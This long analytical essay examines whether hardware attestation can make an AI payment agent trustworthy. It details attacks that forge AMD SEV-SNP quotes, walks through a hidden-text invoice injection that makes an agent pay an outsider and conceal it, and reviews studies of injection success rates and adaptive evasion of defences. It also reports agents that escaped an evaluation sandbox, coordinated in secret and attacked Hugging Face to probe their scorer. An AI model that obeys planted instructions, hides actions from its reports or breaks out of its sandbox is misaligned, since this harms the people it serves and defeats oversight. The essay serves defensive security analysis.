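Another difficulty is that the certificate describes where the processor is, not where someone signed the quote. An attacker who gets to processor 12 for 15 minutes and extracts its key can leave the building and, from anywhere, forge quotes that name processor 12. So can a supplier who extracts the key before delivering the server. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers who can reach the organization's machines from its threat model, and suggests that the organization reset identifying information when it installs a server.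 The organization can also revoke a compromised machine's certificate, but only after it discovers the theft.

Some chip makers and cloud providers offer similar endorsements. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its Intel processors, and AMD can give registered cloud providers an attestation key that identifies them. The Ritual essay found that Microsoft's Azure signed evidence that a confidential virtual machine was in its cloud, but that Google did not do this for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. Google's published firmware, run in a basement, could produce a TDX quote that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

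The AWS system that Proof-of-Guardrail uses avoids this ambiguity because only AWS can sign its documents, so an attacker cannot forge them with a stolen Intel key. However, according to the essay, the system lacks Intel- or AMD-style memory encryption and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

One reader of the essay asked whether this amounts to admitting that TEEs do not work and that everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the endorsement covers only physical custody, which the existing evidence leaves out. A bank that trusts a cloud provider not to tamper with its servers can still use the quote to check which software they run, and the TEE still limits what an intruder in the provider's management systems can do. But the bank again has to trust the provider on physical custody, where the quote is weakest.

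### Restricted membership

A network can also restrict which machines may join. WireTap recommends that networks require further permission before trusting a machine. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them. Secret now admits machines on Azure because Microsoft vouches for them, while other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote.

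This solves part of the problem, but many of these networks promised that anyone could take part, and now someone has to decide who may. Whoever keeps the list of approved participants can also exclude competitors or admit a friend's server.

A bank gives up much less, because it never needed to accept payment orders from unknown machines. It could require the developer to register each processor in advance, and it could then reject quotes from all others, including any that a thief forged with a key from an unregistered server. The register would not stop a dishonest developer who owned the registered server, so the bank would also want the cloud provider to confirm that the server was in its data centre.

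### Changing the memory encryption

The other remedies work around the hardware's weakness. Removing it requires encryption that gives a different result each time the processor writes the same data, and a check that memory returns the latest version of that data. Chuang and colleagues call for research into providing both for very large memories. An update will not add these protections to existing servers, because Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine with new microcode, the low-level instructions it can revise after sale.

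Intel offers an integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. Integrity checking leaves the encryption deterministic, so the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail exploits would remain. It also may not detect old data, because an old value may still match its old check.

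Hardware could also detect tampering. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes new AMD devices with a layer of sensors over the back of the chip, which can prevent the device from starting if someone has tampered with it. These are specialised processors for uses such as defence and networking, with samples due in the second half of 2027. The sensors protect the chip's silicon, whereas the attacks on servers take place on the wires between the processor and its memory.

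With a new encryption engine, the bank would not have to trust anyone beyond the chip maker it already trusts, which is the engine's main advantage over every form of endorsement. But the engine would protect only new processors. A verifier that continued to accept older ones would remain vulnerable to keys stolen from them, so the bank would eventually have to reject servers that still worked.

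## Attacks by a malicious host, patches and errors by verifiers

Extracting a key from the memory bus requires physical access to the server. A malicious cloud host, which confidential computing claims to protect against, can attack without that access. Since autumn 2025, researchers have published several attacks in which a host uses its ordinary control of a machine to make AMD's SEV-SNP sign false quotes. The host doesn't need to steal a key, because a genuine processor signs the quotes.

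If the invoice agent's cloud host is the attacker, certificates of the processor's location do not help, because the processor is in the certified data centre. Channel binding does not help either, because the altered agent runs on the machine that signs the quote and can put its own public key in the quote.

### Fabricked: writes that never reach memory

An AMD server chip contains a small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), which runs firmware signed by AMD. The PSP measures each confidential virtual machine at launch and signs its quotes. It also sets up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and who may write to it. Some of the table's entries protect the table itself.

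The table is in ordinary main memory, and the PSP's writes reach it over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. Routing rules determine which addresses lead to memory and which to devices such as network cards. The PSP sets the rules for memory. The motherboard's start-up firmware (UEFI or BIOS) sets the rules for devices and then sends the PSP a request to lock them. AMD's security model treats this firmware as untrusted.

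*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports two faults in this arrangement. The PSP did not check that the rules were locked. When handling the PSP's requests, the network also applied the device rules first, even if the PSP was writing to memory. Suppose the invoice agent's approved virtual machine has the launch measurement 34, and an altered version that pays the attacker has 58. The host could forge a quote as follows.

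1. It changes the start-up firmware so that the request to lock the rules is never sent.
2. As the PSP sets up the table, the host adds a rule that directs the table's addresses to a device. The PSP's writes never reach memory, but the set-up finishes without an error.
3. The host restores the old rules. The table still holds whatever the host put there, so the host can now write to pages that only the PSP should change.
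4. It starts the approved virtual machine and copies the encrypted measurement, 34, from the PSP's record of that machine.
5. It starts the altered virtual machine and, just before this machine requests a quote, pastes the copy over its measurement.
6. The PSP signs a quote that contains 34.

This worked every time in the researchers' tests. It is possible because the PSP encrypts its records but relies only on the table to prevent changes to them.

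The host can also leave the genuine agent running and turn on debug mode, which lets it read and change the agent's memory. A security review by Google's Project Zero had already proposed using a corrupted record this way. The host cannot read the encrypted debug setting, but overwriting that block has a 50% chance of switching it on, so the expected number of attempts is two. Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 on average over 1,006 experiments, and the whole attack took about 1.6 milliseconds. The host can do this after the agent has sent its quote, so the debug flag is correct when the verifier reads it.

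The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their vendor, which would hinder an intruder in the cloud provider's systems but not a provider that designs its own boards. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They did not try the attack on rented cloud machines, partly because a mistake could have disabled the machines.

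They told AMD in August 2025. According to AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December and published the bulletin the following April. The summary refers to "some Zen 5-based products", but the list of fixes also covers the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, from the two previous generations.

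### BreakFAST: borrowing the security processor's privileges

Fabricked makes the PSP's writes disappear, while BreakFAST redirects them to where they do damage. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) calls this a confused-deputy attack, in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a component that has it into using it for them.

The permission in this case is access to the chip's configuration registers, which hold settings for every part of the hardware. The hypervisor may change some of them, such as those for an audio controller. Only the PSP may change all of them, including the ones that protect confidential memory.

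The researchers found two components that together provide a movable window onto these registers. One sets the window's position, and the other passes reads and writes through it. The window covers 1 megabyte of a 4-gigabyte space, so it has 4,096 non-overlapping positions. The hypervisor isn't allowed to move it.

A malicious hypervisor gets around this by changing the routing rules twice. The first change makes a harmless PSP write to memory land on the component that positions the window. The second makes the PSP read or write through the window, with the PSP's privileges and the attacker's data. The researchers used this to turn off the protection that keeps devices out of confidential memory. They then forged attestation and enabled debug mode, with 100% success in both cases, on Zen 4 (EPYC 9334) and Zen 5 (EPYC 9135) processors.

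BreakFAST requires only hypervisor privileges. An intruder who has taken over a provider's virtualisation software but cannot replace the motherboard firmware is therefore more likely to use BreakFAST than Fabricked.

AMD (2026) divided the problem into two vulnerabilities, rated 5.9 and 8.5 out of 10, and warned that the second might let an attacker run code on the PSP. The fixes came in the same firmware packages as those for Fabricked. Server makers had them about five months before the public disclosure on 12 May 2026.

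### Staleus and StackWarp

Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that interferes with the PSP's memory accesses without redirecting them. Processor cores keep recently used data in caches, and the chip normally checks the caches whenever a component reads memory. The hypervisor changes a register so that the PSP skips this check. The PSP then reads outdated values, and cached data can later overwrite what the PSP has stored. A host can use this to forge the PSP's record of a virtual machine and turn on debug mode.

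The researchers report 100% success on the EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and EPYC 9135 (Zen 5), again with only hypervisor privileges. They informed AMD in September 2025. AMD accepted that the attack was within SEV-SNP's security model and issued an advisory under CVE-2025-54509.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) change what a program does after the quote is produced, without altering the quote. A program keeps temporary values, and the address to return to after each subroutine, in an area of memory called the stack, and a pointer marks its current position there. The hypervisor manipulates this pointer from outside the virtual machine by setting an undocumented configuration bit while the program runs on the other thread of the same processor core. The program may then return to the wrong place or read the wrong value.

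The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA-2048 private key from one faulty signature and get past the password checks in OpenSSH and sudo, two standard Linux tools. A host might try to use it against the invoice agent to make the harness skip the check on changed bank details. The approved harness would have started normally, so its quote would still be correct.

CISPA, the German research centre where most of the team works, describes the flaw as affecting Zen 1 to Zen 5, but AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lists the first two EPYC generations, the 7001 and 7002 series, as unaffected. Neither supports SEV-SNP. AMD released new microcode for the later series in July 2025, six months before it published the bulletin.

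AMD rated StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. The scores are low partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges. Lowering the score for that reason makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already read everything, but in confidential computing the administrator is the expected attacker. A bank that scheduled its responses by score would therefore deal with StackWarp too late. The score for Fabricked is also flawed because it includes no loss of confidentiality, although debug mode lets the host read the victim's memory.

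### New attacks after the patches

*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported two more attacks. Mior again corrupts the Reverse Map Table at start-up, but it sends the PSP's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the host controls. The researchers believe the PSP reads the values back to check them. The card can return the expected values while part of the real table remains unprotected.

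The researchers then read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. Both attacks worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form.

*Mior* (2026) describes this as a software-only attack, though it needs a suitable device and control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware. Servers that run AI models usually already have a graphics card. The attack exploits a different flaw from Fabricked.

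Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, can read secrets but does not forge quotes. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of its saved state into a cache, then recovers the leftover data. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way, but they had altered the test machine to pause when the key was within reach. A real attacker would have to step through the program to find that moment. According to *SKYFALL*, the same method exposes decrypted microcode updates.

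The table compares the six attacks. In each case the attacker controls the hypervisor, so the second column lists only what else is needed.

| Attack | Also needed | Processors | What the host gains | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Start-up firmware | Tested on Zen 5; fixes cover Zen 3 to 5 | Forged quotes, access to memory | November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | – | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | Forged quotes, access to memory | November and December 2025 |
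| Staleus | – | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | Forged records of virtual machines, access to memory | Advisory issued |
| StackWarp | A thread on the victim's core | EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Control over the program's course | Microcode from July 2025 |
| Mior | Start-up firmware and a device | Tested on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Forged quotes, access to memory | Firmware dated August 2026; platform update planned for December |
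| Skyfall | – | AMD EPYC | Secrets from a virtual machine | Microcode dated August 2026; platform update planned for November |

Schlüter and Shinde (2025) had broken the same start-up step with an earlier attack, RMPocalypse. Researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks on the PSP's handling of memory in about 13 months, including RMPocalypse, and more will probably follow Mior.

Besides checking the lock, Schlüter and colleagues recommend that the chip always use the memory rules to route the PSP's memory requests. This more general repair would probably have blocked BreakFAST and Mior too, since both redirect such requests, but not Staleus. The researchers cannot tell whether it would require a new generation of processors.

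### Why most of the findings concern AMD

The concentration of attacks on AMD does not show that Intel's TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues initially considered both, but could not study Intel's memory routing because the mechanism that checks it is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published enough source code and documentation for them to make progress. Google's Project Zero examined whether malicious start-up firmware could undermine TDX and found no weakness, but it also complained in its report about missing specifications and source code.

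Some of the AMD attacks cannot transfer directly to Intel TDX. Staleus depends on a separate security processor, which TDX does not use as its root of trust. The BreakFAST researchers leave open whether Intel has a similar flaw. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged TDX attestation in 2026, but they used a device on the memory bus.

For NVIDIA's graphics processors, the closest findings are the weaknesses described in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which are less serious than a forged report.

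### How a version number restores trust

A patch alone does not protect the bank, because a malicious host can skip it or go back to the old firmware. The quote has to show the bank which firmware version the processor is running, and a processor running old firmware must be unable to produce a quote that shows a newer version.

AMD's solution is to give each chip a different signing key for each firmware version. As Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain, every chip has a secret root seed. Permanent code in the chip hashes the seed repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. In simplified form, for version numbers from 0 to 255:

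secret for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

The firmware receives only the secret derived for its own version. Suppose there were four versions, and each earlier version's secret was calculated from the next version's with a toy hash function that squared a number and kept the remainder after dividing by 97. If version 4 had the secret 5, version 3 would have 25, version 2 would have 43, and version 1 would have 6. An attacker who broke into version 2 and found 43 could calculate version 1's secret. With a real hash function, they would have no practical way to work back to version 3's secret.

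AMD issues a certificate for each of these keys. After an update raises the version number, the chip signs with a new key and the verifier fetches the matching certificate. If a host reinstalls the old firmware, the chip signs with the old key again, and its quotes carry the old version number. Their signatures are still valid, so the verifier has to check the version number and reject them on that basis.

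For Fabricked, AMD lists a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version of 5 on the EPYC 9005 series and 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series. On the 7003 series the minimum is 29, and the verifier must also check a separate bit that records the fix. StackWarp's fix is in the microcode, which has its own version number and minimum. A server could therefore meet the Fabricked minimum and still be vulnerable to StackWarp.

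Verifiers depend on AMD to publish these values, and it has not always done so promptly. It added the minimum versions for StackWarp on 27 February 2026, more than seven months after releasing the microcode. AMD removed the BreakFAST values from its bulletin on 24 September 2026 and now lists none. The same packages fix both BreakFAST and Fabricked, so enforcing the Fabricked minimum may also exclude machines without the BreakFAST fix, but the BreakFAST bulletin gives verifiers no basis for relying on this.

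### A fleet of 1,000 servers

The delay between a patch and its enforcement matters more than the speed of the patch. Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 servers with a flaw like Fabricked. AMD sends the fix to server makers on day 0, the provider receives a tested update on day 60, and its staff then update 50 servers a week. The update takes effect only when a server restarts, so staff have to move customers' virtual machines off it first.

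| Day | Event | Servers updated | Honest servers refused if the bank enforced the new version that day | Bank accepts a forged quote from old firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Server makers receive the fix | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 60 | The provider starts updating | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 130 | Researchers publish the attack | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| 200 | The provider finishes | 1,000 | 0 | Yes |
| 230 | The bank raises its minimum version | 1,000 | 0 | No |

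The provider's updates do not stop a malicious host, as the last column shows. On day 201 every server is up to date, but an intruder with enough control could put the old firmware back on one and forge a quote that the bank would accept. The bank remains exposed for 100 days after the attack is published.

The bank could enforce the new version on day 130. It would then refuse half the fleet, but the invoice agent needs only one of the 500 updated servers. The provider could move agents that handle payments to updated servers first, and the bank could then set a higher minimum version for payment orders than for less sensitive requests.

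Enforcing it much earlier would be difficult, because the bank might not know there was anything to enforce. For Fabricked, 139 days passed between AMD's first fix for the 9005 series and its public bulletin. Schlüter and colleagues point out that under such embargoes, cloud providers have to learn about a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though the provider may be the attacker in this setting.

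### When the version number itself can be forged

This recovery method depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from EPYC 7003 processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, with a two-stage attack that used only software.

The attack first exploited a flaw in how the PSP decrypts its firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details, and nobody had shown that it could be exploited. The flaw let an attacker run their own code on the PSP under an old firmware version. This should have revealed only the secrets of that version and earlier ones.

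The second stage attacks the fuses, tiny components in which the chip permanently stores its secrets. AMD prevented software from reading the sensitive fuses but did not properly prevent it from writing to them. The researchers found they could either add their own public key, so that the chip would accept malicious firmware labeled with a higher version number, or use writes to the fuses to work out the seed one bit at a time.

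With the seed, an attacker can calculate the chip's signing key for every version and forge quotes showing the latest firmware, so raising the minimum version does not help. The bank would have to reject the whole 7003 series or trust the owners of particular machines not to have attacked them. AMD could revoke a compromised chip's certificates, but someone would first have to identify the chip.

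The attack may also weaken the attestation keys that AMD gives to cloud providers, which are one of the remedies for physical attacks. According to Shen and Qin, a chip receives its provider's key through a channel protected by the chip's ordinary signing key, so the provider's key is only as secure as the signing key.

### Errors outside the chip

Even an uncompromised processor gives no protection if the verifier does not check part of the quote, such as a version number or the debug flag. The bank's software also has to treat a result such as "out of date" as a refusal, not a warning.

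Some attacks depend on settings that the host chooses. PowerHooK recovers parts of encryption keys by measuring the processor's power use. AMD responded that the technique relies on access to a power-reporting interface when used against SEV-SNP, and referred to a configuration that SEV-SNP supports. Such an option protects the invoice agent only if the host turns it on and the verifier requires it. Settings that no measurement includes are a bigger problem, because even a careful verifier cannot check them.

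The reference values can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the developer launches the invoice agent in the cloud, copies the measurement from its first quote, and gives that number to the bank. If the host had already replaced the approved image with the altered one, the bank would record 58 as the correct value. It would then accept the altered agent and reject the genuine one. The developer should calculate the value from files that the host has not handled.

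This may be impossible if the cloud provider supplies the virtual machine's firmware without its source code or build instructions. The developer can hash the file, but neither the developer nor the bank can tell what the firmware does. A matching measurement then shows only that the machine runs the same file as before.

Services already in use have also had errors outside the chip. Sardar and colleagues reported relay flaws in Cocos AI and in Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp that new AMD firmware would not have fixed. An audit of a service's own code could also miss Fabricked, because the error was in the processor's firmware and routing. A bank that relies on such an audit should find out which layers the auditors examined and which firmware versions the service's verifier accepted at the time.

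## Prompt injection into a correctly attested agent

An outsider who can only send email can steal from the company even if nobody has attacked the invoice agent's hardware and the bank's verifier makes no mistakes. The theft is possible even when the processor is genuine, fully patched and in a certified data centre, the developer is honest, and an auditor has approved the harness, prompt and guardrail.

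### A theft with valid evidence

1. The outsider sends the accounts mailbox a copy of a real supplier's invoice for €18,400. White text on the white page announces that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells the agent not to mention the change in its daily report.
2. The agent finds a matching purchase order, and the amount is below its €20,000 limit. The model follows the hidden text and prepares a payment to the new account.
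3. The agent connects to the bank with its public key, 08, and receives the nonce 31.
4. Its machine returns a quote with the register value 34 and the report data H(3108) = 4. The bank expects both values.
5. The bank pays €18,400 to the outsider.

The quote is fresh, since the machine produced it after the hijack. Every measurement matches because the email changed no file that the machine had measured. Signed records of the agent's actions would show nothing wrong either. A Proof-of-Guardrail document would show that the guardrail had examined the order and let it through, and a TRACE record would list one permitted call to the payment tool.

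Let f be the measured program, including the harness, prompt and weights, x everything it reads, and r the random numbers it uses to choose tokens.

action = f(x, r)

quote = Sign(H(f), nonce, public key)

The quote depends on f but not on x or r. If x₁ is the genuine invoice and x₂ the fraudulent one, the same program can pay the supplier when given x₁ and the outsider when given x₂. The machine's quotes will be identical apart from the nonce, so the bank will accept both payments or refuse both, whatever rule it applies to the measurements. A longer hash or a better-protected key would not help, because neither would make the quote depend on x.

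Omega's reports do include a hash of the input, so in that system the two reports would differ. But the bank could use the difference only if it already knew which inputs contained harmful instructions. The evidence could also include the payee and the amount. The bank could then compare the payee with its own records, but the protection would come from those records.

The quote still establishes which policy code was in force, which can be very useful. For example, the measured software might include a gateway that holds the only key to the bank's interface and pays only accounts that an employee has confirmed. If the gateway's code is correct, the agent cannot pay an unconfirmed account whatever it reads, and the bank can rely on this without seeing the email. The measurement therefore assures the bank only of those limits on the agent's conduct that the measured program enforces for every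 possible input. The machine also has to measure the list of confirmed accounts, or keep it where the agent cannot change it.

After a theft, the quote also lets investigators rule out a replaced harness or an edited prompt and focus on what the agent read.

### How often hijacks succeed

The bank would need fewer such rules if models reliably ignored hidden instructions. Gray Swan AI has run two large public competitions in attacking AI models, and the results show how often models follow such instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents in March and April 2025, either by writing to them directly or by planting instructions in data they read. The second allowed only planted instructions and attracted 464 participants over three weeks, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are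 AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

Two other teams prepared their attacks in advance. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to refine attacks against a stand-in agent, then tried them on other agents. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 56 fixed attacks in files, terminal output and other places that an agent reads during 40 long computing tasks.

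| Study | Scale | Agents tested | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 successful | 22 models in 44 scenarios | About 3.4% of attempts | Attackers saw the replies and could try again |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 attempts, 8,648 successful | 13 models in 41 scenarios | About 3.2% of attempts; 0.5% to 8.5% by model | The same, but most attacks also had to leave no sign in the agent's reply |
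| Chen and colleagues | 3,876 attack tasks | Four agent frameworks with various models | 55.7% for Google ADK under indirect attack; over 25.2% for Claude Code, the most robust | Attacks refined against a different agent |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 26,220 runs without defences | 19 models | 19.6% on average; 3.2% to 41.9% by model | Fixed attacks, one run of each combination |

These percentages are not comparable. Most attempts in a competition come from people still looking for a wording that works, which lowers the success rate, while DTap's tasks contain only attacks that researchers had already refined. None of the figures is the chance that an ordinary email will hijack an agent, because most emails are not attacks.

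Attackers in the second competition also knew more than the invoice agent's attacker would. They could read the conversation up to the injection, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary, just as the company would see a normal daily report.

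The most resistant model in that competition, Claude Opus 4.5, withstood about 99.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts. Attackers still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Participants used one template, with small changes, to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models by telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel.

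In the INFUSE results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of following planted instructions, 3.2%, but only because a spending cap cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs and completed the user's task in 94.3%, so an agent that completes its task correctly may also have carried out an attacker's instructions.

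An agent's vulnerability to prompt injection depends on its harness as well as its model. When the researchers replayed 456 successful combinations in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models, only 22.4% succeeded again. A bank that knew only which model the invoice agent used would have a poor idea of how easily an outsider could hijack it.

In DTap's tests, agents resisted more attacks in financial services such as PayPal than in email and calendars. The invoice agent reads from one kind of service and pays through the other, and an attacker can exploit the combination. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a calendar note asks the agent to work through a to-do list in a trusted document. Each item looks harmless by itself, but one changes the user's emergency contact to the attacker and another sends a deposit to the emergency contact.

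Newer models resist the attacks in these collections much better. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried handwritten attack templates on browser agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 multi-step attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. But the same models followed instructions hidden in a coding agent's skills (files that teach it a task) up to 100% of the time. Saban concludes that developers have hardened the models mainly for browsing, which attackers have targeted most.

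### Why attackers who adapt do better

A fixed test set contains attacks that existed before the defence, and the designers may have trained the defence on those attacks or similar ones. A real attacker can study the defence first and then look for attacks it misses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a wording, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most of the papers introducing them had reported rates near zero.

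Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

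The attack on a defence called MELON shows how adaptation works. MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tools' outputs. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call was probably prompted by those outputs and not by the user, so MELON flags it. With access to the design, Nasr and colleagues' program found an obvious way around this by adding a sentence that told the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was summarising. The harmful call then appeared only in the first run, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Someone compiling a test set before MELON existed would have had no reason to include that sentence.

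Attackers also need only one success, whereas a test reports an average. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.5%, this is 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. The formula is only a rough guide. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so more attempts may not help in some of them. In others, feedback makes each attempt better than the one before.

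More recent studies support the same conclusion on stronger models. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated attacker that, on scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of cases with one attempt and 42.9% with ten. Human participants averaged 1.0% on that model, though this figure counts every exploratory attempt. The automated attacker did much worse against Claude Opus 4.5. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* used a group of attacking agents that exchanged notes, and found that even the most robust models remained vulnerable to the group's strongest configurations.

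*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar gap for jailbreaks. Fixed templates worked on at most 0.2% of harmful requests despite about 50,000 attempts on each model, while the best adaptive method worked on up to 8.8%.

A test in which every attack fails may therefore show only that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that some earlier automated methods find no successful injections against leading models, although others have broken those models. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 46 scenarios from ten real agent applications, including a banking assistant, to test the attacking tools themselves, but they have published only preliminary results. Human attackers are also still useful. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded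 in 69%.

In INFUSE, explicit instructions to ignore injected text cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, on a subset of tasks and attacks chosen because agents were vulnerable to them. That is a real improvement against careless attackers. But the attacks were fixed and the defence is another form of prompting, so, given the findings above, the 14.3% is probably a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

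Someone attacking the invoice agent would get less feedback than a competitor in an arena, and a clumsy email might alert the company's staff. But they could practice elsewhere first, as a dishonest developer can with a public guardrail. If the harness and prompt are also public, an outsider can build the same agent, use the published measurement to confirm that their copy of the software is exact, and try thousands of emails on it.

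### Relative integrity: what else could the agent have done?

Since no test can show that a model will ignore every hidden instruction, another approach is to prove limits on what a hijack can achieve. In computer security, integrity traditionally means that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted outputs. An agent that pays invoices violates this by design, because an outsider writes the invoice and the agent pays the amount on it.

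Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, proposes a more suitable standard, relative integrity, which compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same runtime rules. The reference agent's model reads untrusted content as data but never follows instructions in it. The real agent has relative integrity if an attacker can make it do only what an attacker could also make the reference agent do, possibly with a different email.

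In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent might receive any of four invoices, and it obeys any instructions in the one it receives.

| Invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference agent do it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice | Pays Bob | Yes | Accepted |
| Tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if an invoice named Mallory as the payee | Accepted |
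| Tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, it pays only once | Rejected |
| Tells the agent to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, it never deletes anything for this task | Rejected |

The formal definition uses a record of each run, TE(τ), which lists the trusted inputs and the effects in order. If the agent reads the task, pays Bob £100 and then reads a cancellation from the user, the record is [task, pay(Bob, 100), cancel]. A run has a sibling if another run has the same trusted inputs but a different record. This normally means that the attacker's content made the difference. Relative integrity then requires the following:

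for every run τ of the agent that has a sibling, the reference agent has a run τ̂ with TE(τ̂) = TE(τ)

The two runs must start from corresponding states, but the reference agent may read different untrusted content. The order of events also matters, because an attacker might delay Bob's payment until after the user has cancelled it. The inputs and effects would be the same as without the delay, but a reference agent that respects cancellations could never make the payment after the cancellation.

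The second row of the table describes the theft from the company. The theft does not violate relative integrity because the outsider could have achieved the same result without hidden text, by printing the false account number in the payee field. The weakness is in the plan, which allows payment to whatever account the invoice gives. A proof of relative integrity would show the bank that a hijacked agent could not make an extra payment or forward the mailbox to a stranger, but it would not have prevented the theft of the €18,400.

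Dongol also analyses a banking task from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. A bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well, so the agent makes both payments and fails the test. One remedy is to withdraw the payment tool as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, but then the agent cannot pay the honest bill either. A better remedy is to allow payments only to a list of the user's known billers, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller a second time. Such a list would have stopped the theft from the company, because the outsider's account would not have been on it.

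Dongol checked the definitions and theorems with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proofs concern simplified models of agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted content. An invoice agent that decides its next step from each email would have to be redesigned before the proofs could apply to it. The definition also does not cover faults in the plan, so an agent that always paid Mallory, whatever the invoice contained, would still satisfy it. A dishonest developer could exploit this, so someone else has to approve the plan, just as someone has to approve the reference values.

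Attestation could make such a proof useful to a remote bank, which would want evidence that the agent runs the rules the proof describes. A quote can provide that evidence if somebody has established that the measured code matches the mathematical model.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An agent can also do harm without an attacker's email. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE notes that OpenAI had deliberately reduced some of its usual safeguards for the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation's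 scorer worked.

OPAQUE cites the incident in support of TRACE, arguing that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls remained in force or what a system did. This is true, but it does not fit the incident very well. If OpenAI had attested the test environment from which the agents escaped, the quote would have matched and proved that the flawed sandbox was running as intended, because OpenAI had chosen the models, the settings and the reduced safeguards.

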